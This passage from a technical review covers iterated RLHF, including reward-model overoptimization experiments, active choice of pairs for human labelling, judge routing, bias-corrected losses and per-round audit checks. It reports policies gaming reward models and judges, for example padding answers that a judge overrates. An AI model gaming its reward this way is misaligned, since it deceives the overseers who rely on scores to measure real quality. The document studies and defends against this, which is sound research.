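More rounds push the first bracket down to zero or below. The second can grow because each new policy produces more of the responses that the judge overrates. In the earlier padding example, each padded answer gains 0.2 from the judge but loses 0.3 in true reward. Compared with never padding, a policy that pads 20%, then 50%, then 90% of its answers gains 0.04, 0.10 and 0.18 in the judge's reward but loses 0.06, 0.15 and 0.27 in true reward.

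With generated prompts, each round also measures its gap on a different set of prompts, so the average gap can fall without any improvement in the policy.

### Four rounds with accurate new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much accurate new labels help. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models 70 million or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model supplied the labels and the final scores. Each of the four rounds went as follows:

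1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model labelled the pairs.
2. A new reward model trained on the labels, always from the same starting weights.
3. The policy trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with a very weak KL penalty.

Wolf and colleagues used eight random seeds for most settings and four for one. They scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies that restarted from the same point stayed above zero even at high divergence.

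They compared three ways of using earlier labels. Pooling the pairs from every round gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest round's pairs did worse, and sampling a constant number of pairs from all the rounds did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. The benefit of pooling therefore seems to come mainly from having more labels, not from mixing old and new ones. Pooling also makes the reward model take longer to train each round.

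Combining the reward models themselves was less effective. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round did nearly as well as pooling the data. Both methods require running every earlier reward model during policy training.

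Restarting each round's policy from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice, although it discards anything the previous policy learned that the labels don't preserve. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights exploited the reward model again in the second round and did not recover, with mean gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement but did not correct the worst runs.

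Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Average scores partly hid this overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling each to the same mean and variance, and found that the distributions moved apart again at high divergence. This comparison can still miss errors because it doesn't compare the two scores for each response. A proxy that reversed the gold ranking could have the same distribution of scores.

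Repeated training may never converge. A reward model is stable here if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining it on the new responses produces the same reward model. Known proofs that retraining converges to a stable reward model assume that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses. Policy training generally violates this assumption. Even a stable reward model could be inaccurate, since repeated training on a biased judge's labels could converge to a model that reproduces the judge's bias.

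The experiment used a fixed set of instructions, so it doesn't test drift in generated prompts. The gold model both supplied the labels and scored the result. If a developer replaced it with a judge, the same curves would show the reward model approaching the judge, but not how the judge differs from people.

### Choosing which pairs people label

Choosing prompts at random can waste a small labelling budget. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that choosing prompts uniformly can leave a constant suboptimality gap, whereas their active selection algorithm shrinks the gap at the rate $1/\sqrt T$ with $T$ labels. Random choice can miss a rare kind of prompt. If that kind makes up 0.1% of a large batch, 400 random labels miss it 67% of the time. If no other prompt reveals what people want there, the policy's response is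 a guess. This matters much more for a guarantee about the worst prompt than for one about the average.

Active methods need a measure of what the existing labels leave uncertain. PbPO uses the difference $v$ between two responses' feature vectors and computes

$$v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_i v_iv_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the pairs labelled so far and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda=1$, and people have labelled 99 pairs that differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. Another pair like these has an uncertainty of 0.01, while a pair that differs by 1 only in the second feature has an uncertainty of 1. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes several recent methods based on D-optimal design, which chooses pairs to make the determinant of a matrix like $\Sigma$ as large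 as possible. Here the second kind of pair would double the determinant, and the first would raise it by 1%.

Removing exploration from PbPO lowered its final scores, but replacing the worst-case reward model with an ordinary one lowered them more, so exploration was not the main source of PbPO's gains.

Another approach uses a reward model to label most pairs and sends the pairs it is uncertain about to a stronger labeller. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as the judge. Policies trained with this routing generally improved more than policies trained with the same number of pairs sent to the judge at random. On RM-Bench, sending 2% of comparisons to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0% to 68.7%. Routing by uncertainty misses pairs where the reward model confidently prefers a polished but wrong answer. On the hard set,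 where style favours the wrong response, accuracy rose only from 44.9% to 45.5%.

The same method could send pairs to people, but there is little evidence that this improves a trained policy. HyPER, as described in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then chooses the mixture. HyPER's experiments tested reward models and response selection, but not DPO or reinforcement learning. The paper itself trains with DPO on both kinds of label, using human labels for selected comparisons and the AI's probabilities for the rest.

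Routing can also be based on where people outperform the AI, rather than on uncertainty. The routing prompt in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) sends items to an AI by default and to a person only when they match patterns on which non-experts with internet access clearly did better. A developer could build a similar list from audit results. It would catch some confident errors that uncertainty-based routing misses, provided the same kinds of error recur.

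In the running example, replacing individual labels removes few errors. Suppose people relabel the 400 pairs on which the judge is least certain. If the judge is right on half of them and people are right on 85%, the number of wrong labels falls by 140, from about 4,290 to 4,150. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because people make more mistakes on close pairs. Finding a recurring error can remove far more. With the length-biased judge, 400 random checks would reveal about 60 errors, all in favour of the longer response. A length penalty or a different judge could then remove many of the 3,000 such errors in the batch.

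Human labels can also correct the training loss. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies a small human-labelled set alongside a larger AI-labelled one, where the two sources prefer responses with different probabilities. The idea behind PPI++ carries over to this setting. With $N$ judge labels $\hat z_i$, $n$ audited pairs with human labels $z_i$, and DPO loss $\ell_i$ on pair $i$, the corrected loss is

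$$\frac1N\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\ell_i(\hat z_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{audit}}\big[\ell_i(z_i)-\ell_i(\hat z_i)\big].$$

If the audit is a random sample of the batch, this expression equals, on average, the loss we would get if people labelled the whole batch. The bracketed term is zero when the person and the judge agree. When they disagree, it equals the policy's margin in favour of the judge's choice, so training reduces that margin.

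With a 30% disagreement rate, only 120 of the 400 audited pairs contribute to the correction, and each has 50 times the weight of an ordinary pair. A large network could memorize those 120 pairs without learning what they have in common, and it could keep reducing the loss this way because the correction has no lower limit.

### Guiding the generator with human examples

Trusted data can also keep the prompts from drifting. R-Few, the method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, uses about 2,300 or 11,600 examples (1% or 5%) from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Zero to five of these examples guide the challenger each time it writes a question. The solver trains on generated and human questions that it answers correctly between 30% and 70% of the time, with extra weight on the human ones.

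The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner trained on the whole of WebInstruct.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human data | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Human data explains only part of R-Few's lead over R-Zero. R-Few also gives the challenger a short warm-up and selects questions differently, and removing either change lowered the larger model's mathematics score by 1.9 points. The gain from using 5% human data instead of 1% is better evidence that human data helped, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

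R-Zero's questions became less varied over the first 50 training steps. A measure based on distinct pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20, then rose as the questions became much longer. Longer questions contain more distinct word pairs even if their content is similar, so the rise probably doesn't reflect a recovery in variety. With R-Few, both length and variety stayed steady, but the R-Few paper does not report whether its majority-vote labels became more accurate.

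The choice of human examples also affects what the model learns. Examples from one subject usually helped most on tests of that subject, though mathematics examples helped across a wider range of subjects. If a generator produces too few prompts on a topic that users care about, the developer can therefore add human examples from that topic.

Seed examples seem to help other generators too. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of prompt a set contains. Without seeds, sets of 1,000 prompts from GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 scored 11.1 and 12.0. Drawing on a whole seed dataset raised the score to 29.1, while expanding a single seed gave a score closer to the seed pool's 20.0. The pool's score isn't directly comparable because the pool had only 175 examples, while every generated set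 had 1,000.

### When label quality rises

In EasyRL, the method in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, the model's own labels became more accurate over three rounds. The method starts with 2,000 fairly easy mathematics problems with known answers and 18,000 harder ones whose answers it doesn't use. After training on the easy problems, the model answers each hard problem twice. If the two answers match, that answer becomes the label. If they differ, the model reconsiders them and accepts a label only when its uncertainty is low enough. Problems still without a label are left for a later round. Each round also trains the model again on the 2,000 problems with known answers.

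Like majority voting, this filter works only if the model already favours the correct answer. The known answers make that more likely at the start. Postponing doubtful problems then gives the model time to improve before it labels them.

Label reliability also depends on the prompts. EasyRL draws its problems from an existing dataset, so each has a definite answer and the set can't drift. In R-Zero, the model being trained writes the questions, and some may be ambiguous or have no correct answer. J-Zero's solver-over-challenger labels became less accurate as its generated tasks got harder. EasyRL shows that a model can improve its labels on a fixed set of well-posed problems, but it gives much less reason to expect this on newly generated prompts.

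The selection steps contributed more than the repetition. Replacing them with unsupervised training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 5.3 points and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 3.9. Doing one round instead of three lowered the scores by 2.2 and 1.6 points, respectively.

The larger model's average on five mathematics tests rose from 38.5% to 45.3%, 46.6% and 50.6% over the three rounds. In the last round, 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained came from six more correct answers on two tests that have only 30 and 40 questions. Yu and colleagues, who include several of EasyRL's developers, later ran more rounds and found that further training improved performance little or reduced it. They suggest that errors had accumulated in the labels.

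### Checks for each round

No experiment has established the best thresholds for a loop that generates its own prompts. The figures below follow from the running example, with 20,000 pairs, 400 audited pairs and people who choose the worse response 15% of the time.

1. **Audit new pairs.** The developer repeats the 400-pair audit in every round. Each flip rate has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points, so the difference between two rounds has a standard error of 4.6, and only a change of about 9 points stands out. Detecting a change of 5 points would take about 1,400 pairs per round. Pairs that people labelled because the judge was uncertain don't belong in this estimate, since they would make the judge look worse than it is.

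2. **Check the flip rate by topic.** A topic with an estimated rate of 35% from 100 pairs has a 95% interval from 21% to 49%, so its labels are probably better than chance but may carry little information. The developer should withhold a topic if the interval includes 50%, then collect more human labels or find another label source. Topics that users raise often deserve the larger samples.

3. **Compare the judge's win rate with people's.** Both compare the new policy with the starting one on the same held-out prompts from users. Random errors pull win rates towards 50%. If the new policy truly wins 70% of comparisons, people who err 15% of the time would report 64%, and a judge that errs 21.4% of the time would report 61%. A judge that reports 70% when people report 55% is therefore probably making systematic errors in the new policy's favour. If this gap widens over the rounds, the policy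 is learning to exploit the judge.

4. **Track the prompts.** A Vendi score or a count of distinct word pairs can reveal repetition, but the developer should compare sets of equal size and record prompt length alongside. The share of each topic also needs comparing with its share among users' prompts. If variety falls or a topic disappears, the generator needs new human examples before the next round.

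5. **Repair the label source.** A clear rise in the flip rate, or a widening gap between the judge and people, is a reason to retrain or replace it. Wolf and colleagues' results favour retraining a reward model from its original weights on all the trusted labels collected so far. The developer should then relabel the stored pairs, which would number 80,000 after four rounds, because pooling them with their old labels would preserve the old errors. The repaired source needs an audit on pairs that it did not train on. Retraining the judge every round, as J-Zero does, doesn't remove the need for this audit.

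6. **Hold back a bad batch.** Yu and colleagues propose rescoring a random sample at intervals, withholding the batch if the scores diverge by more than a set margin, and returning to an earlier checkpoint when the data look corrupted. They have not tested these rules. Rescoring should use people or an independent judge, since a frozen reward model would simply return the same scores.

7. **Stop when people no longer prefer the new policy.** With 400 comparisons against the previous round's policy, a win rate of 55% is two standard errors above an even split. Smaller gains can still add up, so the developer can also compare policies two rounds apart. If neither comparison shows a clear gain, the developer should keep the best audited checkpoint and put the remaining labelling budget into repairing the label source. Any further training should restart from the original fine-tuned model, because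 policies that have already exploited a reward model are hard to recover.
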